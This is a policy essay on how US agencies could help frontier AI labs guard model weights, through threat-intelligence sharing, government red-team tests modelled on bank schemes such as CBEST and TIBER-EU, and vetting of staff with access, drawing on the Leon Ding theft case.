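| Level | What an agency could tell a lab | Who would use it | What a lab could tell the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Whether foreign states are after frontier models, and how the threat may change | Executives deciding what to spend | Business plans that change its exposure, such as a data centre abroad |
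| Operational | Which group is running a campaign, and its usual methods | Managers choosing defences | Weaknesses that tests and exercises have revealed |
| Tactical | Addresses, domains, malicious files and flaws that attackers are using now | Analysts, the same day | Traces on its own network; attackers' use of its models |

Labs can offer threat intelligence in return because hackers also use their models. OpenAI and Google have published reports on people who used their models for malicious purposes, which can include writing malware or phishing emails. A lab may therefore see signs of an attack while the attackers are still preparing it.

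Strategic information could change how much a company spends on security. Suppose its directors put the yearly chance of a theft that would cost the company $2 billion at 2%. Eliminating that risk would be worth up to $40 million a year to them. If a secret briefing convinces them that the chance is 10%, the figure rises to $200 million. Neither figure includes the harm to everyone else. An industry expert told RAND's team that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. The 2011 defence pilot supports the complaint about tactical data, since only two of its 52 detections came from NSA data that the companies lacked.

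Information about how attackers operate is more useful than a list of their addresses when they leave few fixed traces. In 2023 American agencies warned companies that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, was "living off the land", or using the administrative tools already on its victims' machines. Defenders can't block those tools, but if they know how the group uses them, they can look for that pattern.

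### One warning from start to finish

Mitch and colleagues outline how a warning about a phishing campaign, which uses deceptive messages to gain unauthorized access, could pass from an intelligence agency to the labs and back. This example follows their steps with invented details.

Suppose an agency intercepts messages showing that a foreign unit is inviting engineers at several labs to review a fake conference paper. The link in the invitation installs a program that steals sign-in tokens. The agency's report is secret mainly because it would reveal how the agency is listening to the attackers, so analysts write a tearline, a version that omits the source and can be read by people without clearance. The tearline describes the invitation, lists two domains and the program's digital fingerprint, and gives the dates when the attackers used them. With the dates, the labs can avoid checking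 many harmless matches in a year of logs. Attackers often rent their servers, so an address used in the attack in October may have belonged to an ordinary business in June.

The intelligence agency sends the tearline to one lead agency, which passes it to the labs' security teams. Each lab searches its email, sign-in records and domain lookups and reports the result, even if it finds nothing. Suppose two of six labs find the invitation, three find no trace and one never replies. The three negative reports help the agency judge how wide the campaign is, but it can't tell whether the sixth lab is clean, never searched, or found something embarrassing.

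The lead agency combines the reports, removes the labs' names and sends the result to the intelligence agency. The two labs that found traces then receive more detail. One of them may also have found a third, previously unknown domain, which can go into the next tearline.

Each step takes time, and some of the secret signatures in the defence pilot were out of date before anyone used them. Protecting the source can delay a warning much longer. If six labs block the same obscure domain within an hour, the attackers may guess that someone is reading their messages. The agency may decide to say nothing, or wait until a private security firm finds the domain, so that the warning could plausibly have come from the firm. The labs would not know about this decision, so they shouldn't take a month without warnings as a sign of safety.

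Removing names also protects a lab much less in a group of six than in a group of six hundred. A report that mentions an unusual storage system or a particular type of chip could identify the lab to many engineers in the industry. Labs might reasonably ask the lead agency to let them check the wording before the report goes to anyone else.

### Tearlines or cleared staff

The government could instead clear a few people at each lab to read the secret report itself. Mitch and colleagues expect this to allow deeper collaboration, but it limits who at each lab can receive the information. It also requires access to a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room approved for handling secret intelligence. Google already handles classified data, while newer labs may lack the facilities. Anthropic has asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the industry.

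Suppose a lab's cleared head of security reads in a classified report that a foreign service has recruited someone at the firm that maintains the lab's cooling equipment. They can't take the report back to the office or discuss it with colleagues who lack clearance, who may include the chief executive and the engineers who control the doors. They might be able to order a review of every building contractor and call it routine, but showing a sudden interest in the cooling firm could reveal the secret.

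A cleared head of security can ask the agency to release one sentence, for instance that the lab should recheck anyone who has worked on cooling since March. An analyst in Washington would probably not have thought of that sentence, because it requires knowing both the classified intelligence and the building. A few cleared employees can therefore improve the tearlines, the portions of classified reports written for wider release, so a lab has good reason to want both cleared employees and tearlines.

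Whether tearlines or clearances would serve a lab better depends on the kind of information. Tearlines suit tactical information because analysts have to load it into software on ordinary networks. For strategic information, clearances work better, since a few directors can raise a budget without telling everyone why. These clearances don't always have to be permanent. In 2013, while hackers were knocking American banks' websites offline, the FBI gave bank executives temporary clearances so that it could brief them.

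### What the FBI can do for a company

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. Much of its advice to companies is general. It runs InfraGard, a programme that sends threat reports to companies in critical infrastructure, and it publishes notices about flaws that hackers are exploiting. A December 2024 notice covered malware aimed at web cameras and video recorders. The FBI also issues advisories with other agencies, such as one in October 2024 about Iranian hackers breaking into infrastructure companies by guessing passwords.

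A specific warning is more valuable than a general one. An FBI agent might tell a company that a foreign service is targeting one of its employees, or that one of its computers is contacting a server that spies are known to use. The warning has to reach someone who will act on it. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to report that Russian hackers had broken into its network, but the technician who took the call wasn't sure the caller was from the FBI. A lab can easily avoid this problem by agreeing on a named contact with its local FBI office and giving that person the authority to wake colleagues at night.

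A company that suspects an employee can review work email, door records and file access, and it can dismiss the person. With a court's approval, FBI agents can search the employee's home or tap their phone. They can also obtain records from banks and cloud companies, and ask the intelligence agencies whether the employee's new business partner is a known foreign intelligence officer. The answer may clear an innocent employee.

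Investigators may prefer to leave a suspect in place for a few weeks to find out who is giving the instructions, while the lab wants the person kept away from the weights immediately. One compromise is to move the suspect to a project with nothing worth stealing, but the move may alert them. A lab would be wise to agree with investigators beforehand that it can cut off access to the weights at any time, because a later conviction would not undo the theft.

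In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken over 2,000 pages of Google's secret AI documents and was quietly setting up a company in China. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith says the case should serve as a warning as well as a successful prosecution, and asks what government and industry changed afterwards. Google is one of the technology companies that already take part in classified intelligence-sharing, but that did not prevent the theft. The case is evidence that the FBI can help to punish a thief, but much weaker evidence about whether earlier government help could have stopped this one.

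### What sharing schemes have achieved

Governments have set up many channels for telling companies about threats. Mitch and colleagues conclude that many of these channels were little used or did not improve the quality of the information. They cite a 2020 audit by the DHS Inspector General, whose title refers to "limited progress" in 2017 and 2018 on sharing information under the Cybersecurity Act.

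Companies have mostly relied on sources other than industry bodies and government for their threat information. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) are industry bodies through which firms in one sector can warn each other. In a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey, which RAND also cites, only 17% of respondents called ISACs and similar bodies their primary source of threat information. The figure for government programmes was similar, at 15% to 18%. The respondents worked in IT at North American and British organisations that already used threat intelligence, so their employers were probably more likely than the average company to use such schemes.

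The survey covered respondents' main source of information, so it is weaker evidence against ISACs than it looks. A company might get most of its information from a commercial supplier and still receive its most important warning of the year from an ISAC. Banks have had an ISAC since 1999, and it has a good reputation, but there seems to be no public count of the attacks it has stopped.

In its interviews, RAND also heard complaints that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies don't know which of the many agencies to deal with. This evidence is thin, because the study's notes cite an industry expert interviewed on 12 March 2025 for these complaints and for the one about tactical data, so they may all come from one person. But the complaints match older research and what DHS's own inspectors heard about its secret indicators.

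More information can make security worse. Mitch and colleagues warn that a team with more reports than it can process may miss an important one. They want the labs and the government to begin by discussing what each side needs and what the other can supply.

A small group of AI labs may do better, because research on sharing suggests that a few companies that trust each other can pass on relevant warnings faster than a large forum can. Frontier labs also face many of the same attackers, who want much the same thing from each lab. But the labs are fierce rivals, and reporting a break-in embarrasses a lab and helps its competitors.

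### Legal exposure

A lab's lawyers may object to sharing threat information even when its security staff want to. Admitting a breach could help a customer or shareholder sue. Regular meetings between competitors also raise antitrust concerns, since companies that meet to discuss attackers could go on to discuss prices or agree on which customers to refuse.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address these worries. (The act has the same initials as the agency CISA.) According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. They must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

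A malicious address plainly counts as an indicator under the act, but a warning that a named engineer left a lab under suspicion probably doesn't. A lab that circulated such a warning could face claims for defamation or breach of privacy. The act therefore helps least with information about people, which is the core of counterintelligence. It also doesn't clearly allow the labs to agree to slow down for the sake of security.

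Distillation is a harder case because the rival may use ordinary customer accounts without breaking into anything. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the act's definitions could already cover much of what AI needs but that Congress should add distillation. Mitch and colleagues also want Congress to make clear that the act protects AI labs and covers flaws specific to AI systems.

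The act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Since then it has lapsed, and Congress has revived it through a series of short extensions. The latest, reported in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026), expires on 11 December 2026, the same day as government funding. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another temporary funding bill, possibly until February or March, as the most likely outcome. Earlier funding bills also extended the act, so another short extension is a reasonable guess.

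A long renewal of the information sharing law has support in both parties. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill contains one, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

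Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were about to start or expand. AI labs are in that position. A lab drafting its first agreement has to consider whether it will be protected for reports it sends after the act expires, whereas a large bank that has shared information for decades will probably carry on through a short lapse. One Senate bill would have protected companies retroactively for an earlier lapse, but Congress hasn't passed it.

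### What AI companies can use now

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promised an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. In early 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that agencies were still circulating a draft memo and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel it had to build a second group of its own. There seems to be no public record that the centre has opened.

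An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and it would share information about AI-related threats across all critical infrastructure. This would be useful to a hospital worried about phishing emails written by AI, but no lab would tell hospitals and water companies that a spy had approached one of its engineers. Mitch and colleagues suggest creating an AI centre only if the labs show that they want one. It could be a special-interest group inside the existing ISAC for information technology, which already has such a group for data centres.

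In July 2026, the White House announced another body, a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about vulnerabilities that AI models find in other people's software (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). A lab may benefit when someone fixes a program it also uses, but the group's work is not aimed at protecting model weights.

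The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit set up by leading AI companies, comes closer to what the labs need. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The group is small and its members have similar things to protect, but how often they warn each other about spies is not public. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry body, concentrates on standards and open-source tools.

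Several government channels are also open to at least some labs. NSA's AI Security Center shares threat intelligence with companies that do defence work. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative collects voluntary incident reports, removes identifying details and shares them. It has also run exercises with AI companies and written a playbook for them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to give AI that status and make CISA the lead agency. The designation would open more federal services to the industry.

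CISA's own position is uncertain, though. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, November 2026) reported that the agency had been absent from public discussion of the new White House task force on AI. Daniel says CISA has also been sending companies fewer alerts because of cuts to staff and funding. A lab that notices unusual activity could reasonably call the FBI, NSA or CISA, and no single lead agency has been chosen.

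The most specific public warning so far is the advisory on distillation that NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026. Any lab can read the operational intelligence in it without a clearance, but so can the Chinese companies it names. The labs had good evidence of their own, because distillation happens through their customer accounts. According to Feith, the White House said in April that foreign entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

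The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a November report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Sharing information between labs could help a lot here. Suppose a reseller opens 400 accounts at one lab, each is used to ask a modest number of questions, and the lab sees nothing linking them. If another lab has found that the same reseller opened a similar batch there and shares this, both can investigate the reseller.

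### The proposals before Congress

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with foreign spying on AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers the hearing. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies as well as government secrets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed the shift to counterterrorism after 2001, which drew people away from tracking Chinese espionage. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies.

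The government's protection of quantum research is a model for how it could do more for AI. Recent executive orders on quantum computing direct the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect this research from foreign spies. National security agencies have also been told to help protect advanced AI, but Defense One notes that AI has no dedicated counterintelligence framework of this kind.

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the same committee the most detailed plan. Feith argued that a start-up can become strategically important within months, before any national security official has heard of it. The intelligence agencies, working with the FBI and several departments, should look for companies that cross this "counterintelligence threshold". The government would then offer them a graduated partnership. At first a company would get better threat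 intelligence, a named contact, voluntary security assessments, and advice on insiders and foreign investors. It could face stronger obligations if it received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

Feith proposes a "government-industry security compact" for frontier labs. The government would supply classified intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and coordinate rapidly with the labs during an incident. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response. The compact would cover hacking, insiders and distillation.

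The threshold is less useful for the labs than for the companies that work with them, because the government already knows about OpenAI and Anthropic. It could much more easily overlook a data-labelling firm with access to an unreleased model, and the Mythos Preview episode began with people at such a firm. Extending the graduated partnership to a lab's contractors would fill a gap that a compact with the labs alone would leave.

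The compact has a different weakness. The testimony doesn't define "serious standards" or say what would happen to a lab that accepted the intelligence but failed to meet them. Withholding warnings as a punishment would make a theft more likely, so the threat would not be very credible. The government could instead withhold contracts, but that would only influence labs that want them. Without a credible penalty, meeting the standards would be voluntary.

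It is also unclear how much other work the plan would displace. Investigators who study AI labs are not studying other targets, and McMaster himself complained about attention moving from one threat to another. None of the public testimony estimates how many thefts the extra work would prevent. The omission may be unavoidable, since much of the relevant evidence is secret, but it leaves Congress to judge the plan largely on the word of people who have spent their careers in national security.

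Other objections concern the people such a programme would watch. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that some speakers at a June hearing of the House Select Committee on China cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The Justice Department ended an earlier campaign against economic espionage, the China Initiative, in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused the initiative of ethnic profiling.

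Feith says security must protect civil liberties and openness but doesn't explain how. AI labs employ many researchers born abroad, including in China, and a foreign intelligence service that wants to recruit one has to approach them at some point. The researcher is then the only person at the lab who knows about the approach. Researchers who expect to come under suspicion for reporting it have a strong reason to keep quiet.

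## Testing by government attack teams

A lab that receives a good warning about a foreign service's methods still doesn't know whether its defences would stop them. It can find out by asking a red team to try those methods. A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, and several American agencies have one. These teams test a lab's security, unlike the government's pre-release evaluations, which measure what a model can do.

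### From permission to retest

Breaking into a company's network without its consent is a crime, so a test begins with a written agreement. It lists the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may not use and the people who can order a halt. Only a few people at the company, often called the control group, know about the test. They do not tell the security operations centre, because they want to learn whether its analysts notice the attack.

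The agreement also sets the testers' goals, called flags. The obvious flag at an AI lab is the weights file, but copying it would create another copy to protect. The lab could instead challenge the testers to extract a file of random numbers that is as large as the real weights and guarded in the same way.

The testers then spend weeks or months looking for a way in and moving towards the flag as quietly as they can. They log every action and regularly update the control group. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account, and record that the outer defences held. Without leg-ups, the testers might spend three months trying to get in and learn nothing about the internal defences.

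Afterwards, the testers report which routes worked, and the defenders add what, if anything, they saw at each step. The company decides who will repair each weakness and by when, and then someone tests the repairs. A good retest changes the details of the attack, because defenders who have learned to recognise one tool may miss another that does the same job.

In a purple-team exercise, the attackers (red) and the defenders (blue) work together openly. The attackers announce each step, and the defenders check whether their tools recorded it. If the tools missed it, the defenders can write a new rule and repeat the test the same afternoon. This teaches the defenders quickly and carries less risk of disruption than an unannounced test, but it can't show whether they would have noticed an attack they weren't expecting.

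### What a government team adds

Labs can already hire commercial testers, and some do. Mitch and colleagues argue that government teams could add to this work. Some of them draw on classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers operate, so they can imitate a particular adversary more accurately. They have also worked on the isolated networks that governments use for secrets, which resemble the ones SL5 would require. They can also test for longer than commercial providers, whose typical engagement the RAND team estimated at two to three months based on the providers' websites.

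Secret knowledge is awkward to use in a test, though, because testers who break in by a method known only from classified intelligence may not be able to tell the lab's engineers how they got in. The engineers would then need a version of the test report without the classified details (a tearline), or a colleague with a security clearance to decide on the repair.

### Five months inside a federal agency

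In early 2023 a CISA team imitating a foreign state attacked a large, unnamed civilian agency in an assessment that lasted about eight months. Federal law allows CISA to test other agencies this way without warning or permission. The team got in through a server that the agency had not updated and, separately, through an employee who fell for a phishing message. It took over the agency's main network, reached its most sensitive systems and crossed into a partner organisation through an existing connection.

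The agency's security centre did not catch the team. After meeting its first goals, the team tried to attract attention by using a wider and often cruder range of methods. CISA told the centre about the test after five months, because these assessments start in secret and end with the two sides working together. The centre did not appear to be investigating the team's activity at that point.

The team had left plenty of evidence. Security software had blocked several of its tools, but analysts did not always review the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating odd traffic without telling the security centre. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so some records of the break-in could have disappeared before anyone looked for them. Its defenders did not monitor the agency's domain lookups because they believed its parent organisation was doing so. A lab that joins a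 shared monitoring centre could easily make the same mistake unless the agreement specifies who monitors what.

For the remaining three months, attackers and defenders worked together. CISA held weekly meetings but withheld the file names and domains it had used, so the defenders had to learn to recognise an intruder's behaviour. They responded faster to known methods and found activity they had missed. The tested agency removed over 30% of its service accounts, rebuilt groups of servers from scratch and began checking for servers that sent unusual data out. These repairs were worthwhile, but the defenders knew a team was in their network, so only another secret test could show whether they would now catch an unexpected intruder.

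The case is a good argument for using outside testers. The agency's analysts were used to catching in-house red teams with familiar habits, and an outside team with different habits evaded nearly all their detection rules. Google and Microsoft also have in-house teams. The case is a much weaker argument for using testers with secret knowledge, because the outside team relied largely on a known software flaw, weak passwords and poor separation between systems. A skilled commercial team might have done as well given five months.

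### How regulators test banks

The closest thing to a pooled testing service for rival companies is CBEST, a banking programme that British regulators have run since 2014. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators select important financial firms and oversee each test, but the firms hire private companies to carry out the attacks. These companies need accreditation from the Bank, and 16 had it when RegTech Analyst published *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks*.

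The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about ten weeks for one company to work out who might attack a bank and how, and about 14 weeks for another to carry out the attack on the bank's live systems. Including preparation and reporting, a project usually takes nine to 12 months. The test has no pass mark. The tested bank agrees a repair plan with the regulators, who then supervise the work for six to 12 months or longer.

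Some of the rules deal with cheating. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left its weakest systems out of the test or warned its analysts about it, and the bank must report testers who manipulate the results.

The European Central Bank (ECB) coordinates a similar method for the EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, followed by a replay in which attackers and defenders review the events together. In 2025 the ECB also made a purple-team exercise compulsory at the end of each test. Authorities in different countries can accept the same test, which would help a lab if the American, British and European governments all wanted reassurance.

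TIBER-EU began as a voluntary scheme, but since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required designated financial firms to undergo such tests. Firms are usually tested every three years, though the ECB can change the interval for the large banks it supervises (ECB 2025). Detailed rules followed in July 2025. According to the National Law Review, a firm has three months from notification to submit its initial plan and six to submit a detailed scope.

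### What the bank tests have found

British regulators publish the common findings without naming the banks. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic: missing software updates, passwords kept in spreadsheets, accounts with too much access, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. Some firms were also poor at detecting data leaving their systems, which for an AI company is the last chance to stop a theft of weights.

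These are among the most closely supervised companies in Britain, and the programme had been running for more than ten years. Young AI companies that have grown very fast probably have at least some of the same faults.

The results don't show whether the tests make banks safer. The regulators don't say how many tactics failed, so 36 successes per test could mean that defences were weak or that the testers tried many tactics. They also don't report how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, and different firms take part from year to year, so even a series of these reports would not show whether any one bank had improved. The regulators don't compare break-ins at tested and untested banks either. A fair comparison would be hard because they test the most important firms, which probably also attract the most attackers.

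Passing one of these tests would be weak evidence that a lab meets SL5. The testers have a few months and must obey the law, so they can't blackmail an engineer or place an agent in the company for years, as an SL5 attacker could. A lab learns much more from failing, because if a small team can reach the weights in 14 weeks, a state almost certainly could too.

### Quarterly attacks on AI labs

The most ambitious proposal comes from an essay published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Under the proposal, NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command (the military's hacking force) would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The teams would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an insider's credentials. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

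If every lab had a test each quarter, the tests would have to be short, and the labs would lose the long campaigns that are one of the main reasons to use a government team. The European rules require nearly a full quarter for the attack alone, and CISA's team worked for five months before it told the defenders. A bank may also need a year to finish repairs, so a team that returned after three months would find many of the same holes.

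The three-year interval between tests for banks is too long for a lab whose systems and models change every few months. A sensible compromise might be one long secret test a year, plus a short purple-team exercise whenever the lab builds a new cluster or changes how it stores weights.

Staffing would be a problem under either schedule. Testing six labs quarterly would require 24 tests a year, almost twice the 13 on which Britain based its published findings for 2025. Mitch and colleagues report that government red teams already struggle to keep staff and meet the military's demand, and CISA's team shrank in 2025. The CIA's role also raises a legal question, because the 1947 law that created the agency bars it from internal security functions. Lawyers would have to settle what it could do at a company in California, even with the company's consent.

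### The free tests, and why labs might refuse them

Mitch and colleagues at RAND make the more modest proposal that the government extend free testing to American frontier labs. NSA can already test defence contractors at no charge, and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test that a critical infrastructure organisation requested. The teams would have some preparation, since military red teams have been developing tests for AI systems with national laboratories and universities since at least 2022.

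RAND's security levels call for testers who periodically try to break in and take the weights, but Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for doing this. As part of a government testing programme, the labs and the government could write one together, much as the British regulators did for banks.

Price is unlikely to determine whether frontier labs accept government testing, because they can afford commercial testers. According to Mitch and colleagues, labs may worry about exposing trade secrets and customers' private data, and about disruption during the test. They may also fear that officials who see their weaknesses will make further demands.

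The bank tests partly address most of these worries. A control group can stop the test at any time. Before sending the report to the regulators, the bank removes staff names, internet addresses and other technical details, which also makes the report less useful to a thief. A lab could ask for the same terms and use a decoy file, so the testers never need to touch real weights.

The fear of scrutiny is harder to answer, because scrutiny is the purpose of the tests in banking. Regulators read the results and supervise the repairs, and a bank can't withdraw, whereas a lab that volunteers for a free test can. If officials use the findings against the lab, other labs will probably decline the next offer, but if nobody follows up, the lab may leave expensive repairs undone. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with purple-team exercises to build trust, which would be sensible as long as they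 don't permanently replace secret tests.

### When the tester also collects flaws

NSA and Cyber Command also break into foreign networks, sometimes through software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Suppose an NSA team testing a lab finds such a flaw in a widely used program, and one of the users is a foreign ministry that NSA wants to spy on. Telling the maker would get the lab a fix but may lose NSA its way into the ministry's network, while keeping quiet would leave the lab exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

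The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by NSA. Other agencies have five business days to declare an interest. Representatives of ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce, the CIA and the Pentagon, then weigh the flaw's intelligence value against how widely people use the software and how much harm an attacker could do. They vote if they can't agree, and an agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If they keep it secret, they must reconsider the decision every year.

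The charter favours disclosing flaws unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't check what share of flaws agencies disclose. The intelligence director's office reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 budget year, but not how many they kept secret. Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA had reportedly used one flaw for more than five years before its tool for exploiting it leaked. The 2017 WannaCry attack then exploited the same flaw and disrupted hospitals and companies around the world.

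The process would protect a lab less than it seems to. Companies have no part in its decisions, and agreements with private suppliers or foreign partners can restrict what the government may disclose. The charter also excludes misconfigured systems, which account for many of the weaknesses that red teams find. The lab's contract with the testers would have to set the rules for those. It should require the testers to report every weakness they find on the lab's network and bar them from passing any to colleagues who conduct operations.

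IFP's plan faces this conflict because the teams would attack using undisclosed flaws, and the labs would then repair the flaws the teams exploited. A lab can't fully repair a flaw that the agency won't describe. The agencies might also hesitate to use their best flaws in an exercise, since the lab's logs could reveal those flaws.

Leg-ups can avoid much of the problem. The control group could give the testers control of one machine, as if they had captured it using a secret flaw, and see how far they get. The lab would learn whether its other layers of defence hold, without NSA having to reveal anything. Accredited private testers could also run this kind of exercise, using scenarios the intelligence agencies had helped write.

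## Vetting the people who can reach the weights

Some people at a lab must run, move and repair the systems that hold the weights, and their permissions get them past many of the defences that stop a hacker. A security test can show how far an attacker could get with an insider's password, but not which employees might misuse their own access. Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before they get such access, and often afterwards too. The government could supplement these checks with its own records on foreign spies, terrorism suspects and border crossings.

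### What Google's checks missed

Google hired Linwei (Leon) Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding*, he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted material into the Notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The charges did not mention model weights.

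Google's precautions included logging certain file transfers, restricting these secrets to staff who needed them, and comparing door-badge records with the locations people signed in from. It also limited network access for employees travelling in China. Ding nevertheless spent five months in China from October 2022, raising money for a start-up that had offered him the job of chief technology officer, and later founded his own company.

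Google noticed only when Ding uploaded another batch of files on 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his older network activity and found the 500 files only after it learned, three weeks later, that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China.

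A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the job offer and the copying came three years later. Google's best chance was to search a year or two of Ding's logs as soon as it caught the first upload. Border records would have contradicted the badge scans, but Google needed the government's help to check them. No existing service tells an employer when its staff leave the country, and many employees would object to one.

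Ding was convicted in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts and let the others stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, and thought the evidence merely suggested a wish "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)) and is appealing.

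So even at the end of 2023, a search for ties to foreign intelligence might have cleared him.

### Three kinds of government check

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could vet a lab's staff. Only the first exists in a form that a lab could join with little new setup.

| | Full personnel clearance | Tailored investigation | Pass-or-fail name check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee discloses | About ten years of homes and jobs; relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, police record; fingerprints | Whatever the new programme asks for, probably part of the same form | Name, date of birth and other identifying details |
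| Who decides | The government | The lab, after seeing the government's findings | The government passes or fails the person; the lab acts on the result |
| Time | About 223 days for Top Secret, 176 for Secret | Unknown; a few weeks if it resembles the preliminary checks on federal hires | Unknown; probably days, and longer for doubtful matches |
| Foreign nationals | No, with rare exceptions | Possibly | Yes |
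| New authority | A decision that work on weights is in the national interest | New legal powers, a programme and procedures | A lead agency, and probably permission to search the databases for this purpose |

For a full clearance, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) collects records and interviews people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the results. A foreign relative or a large debt doesn't automatically rule someone out, and an applicant who is refused can appeal. But clearances exist to give people access to government secrets, which an engineer who handles only model weights doesn't need. The government would have to extend the system to such people on the ground that their work matters to the nation.

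Official reports on clearance waiting times measure different things. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases in early 2026, but this covers only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. More recent figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, are 97 days for the investigation and another 126 for the adjudicator's decision, so a lab should probably plan for seven or eight months. GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 statistics it sampled, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job board's blog.

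DCSA says AI is cutting its background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if every Top Secret investigation finished instantly, applicants would still wait 126 days for a decision.

Mitch and colleagues worry that AI staff would add to DCSA's backlog of clearance cases. If six labs each put forward 150 people, the 900 new cases would be less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 pending in spring 2026, so the added load seems minor unless the labs want to clear everyone. The wait for clearances would be a much bigger problem for the labs. Even CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

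People with clearances also enter continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check them against criminal, financial and terrorism databases and alert DCSA to anything new. This suits the insider problem better than a single check because people change after they are hired. The alerts are useful only if someone deals with them quickly. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA is gathering more information on how it handles alerts, after complaints from contractors.

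A tailored investigation would borrow parts of this process, such as the search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. A major advantage is that it could cover foreign nationals. But American investigators can't conduct interviews in Shanghai, so a clean result for someone who arrived from there two years ago may mean only that the agencies hold no record. If the result is bad, the government may tell the lab that it has a concern but refuse to say what it is. The lab then has to make a decision that affects someone's career, based on a concern it can't test or explain to the person.

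The citizenship rule for clearances is partly a policy choice. Britain's Security Check, which gives access to secret material, normally requires about five years' residence, and foreign nationality does not by itself disqualify an applicant. An American check for people with access to weights could set its own residence rule, because the weights belong to companies and are not state secrets.

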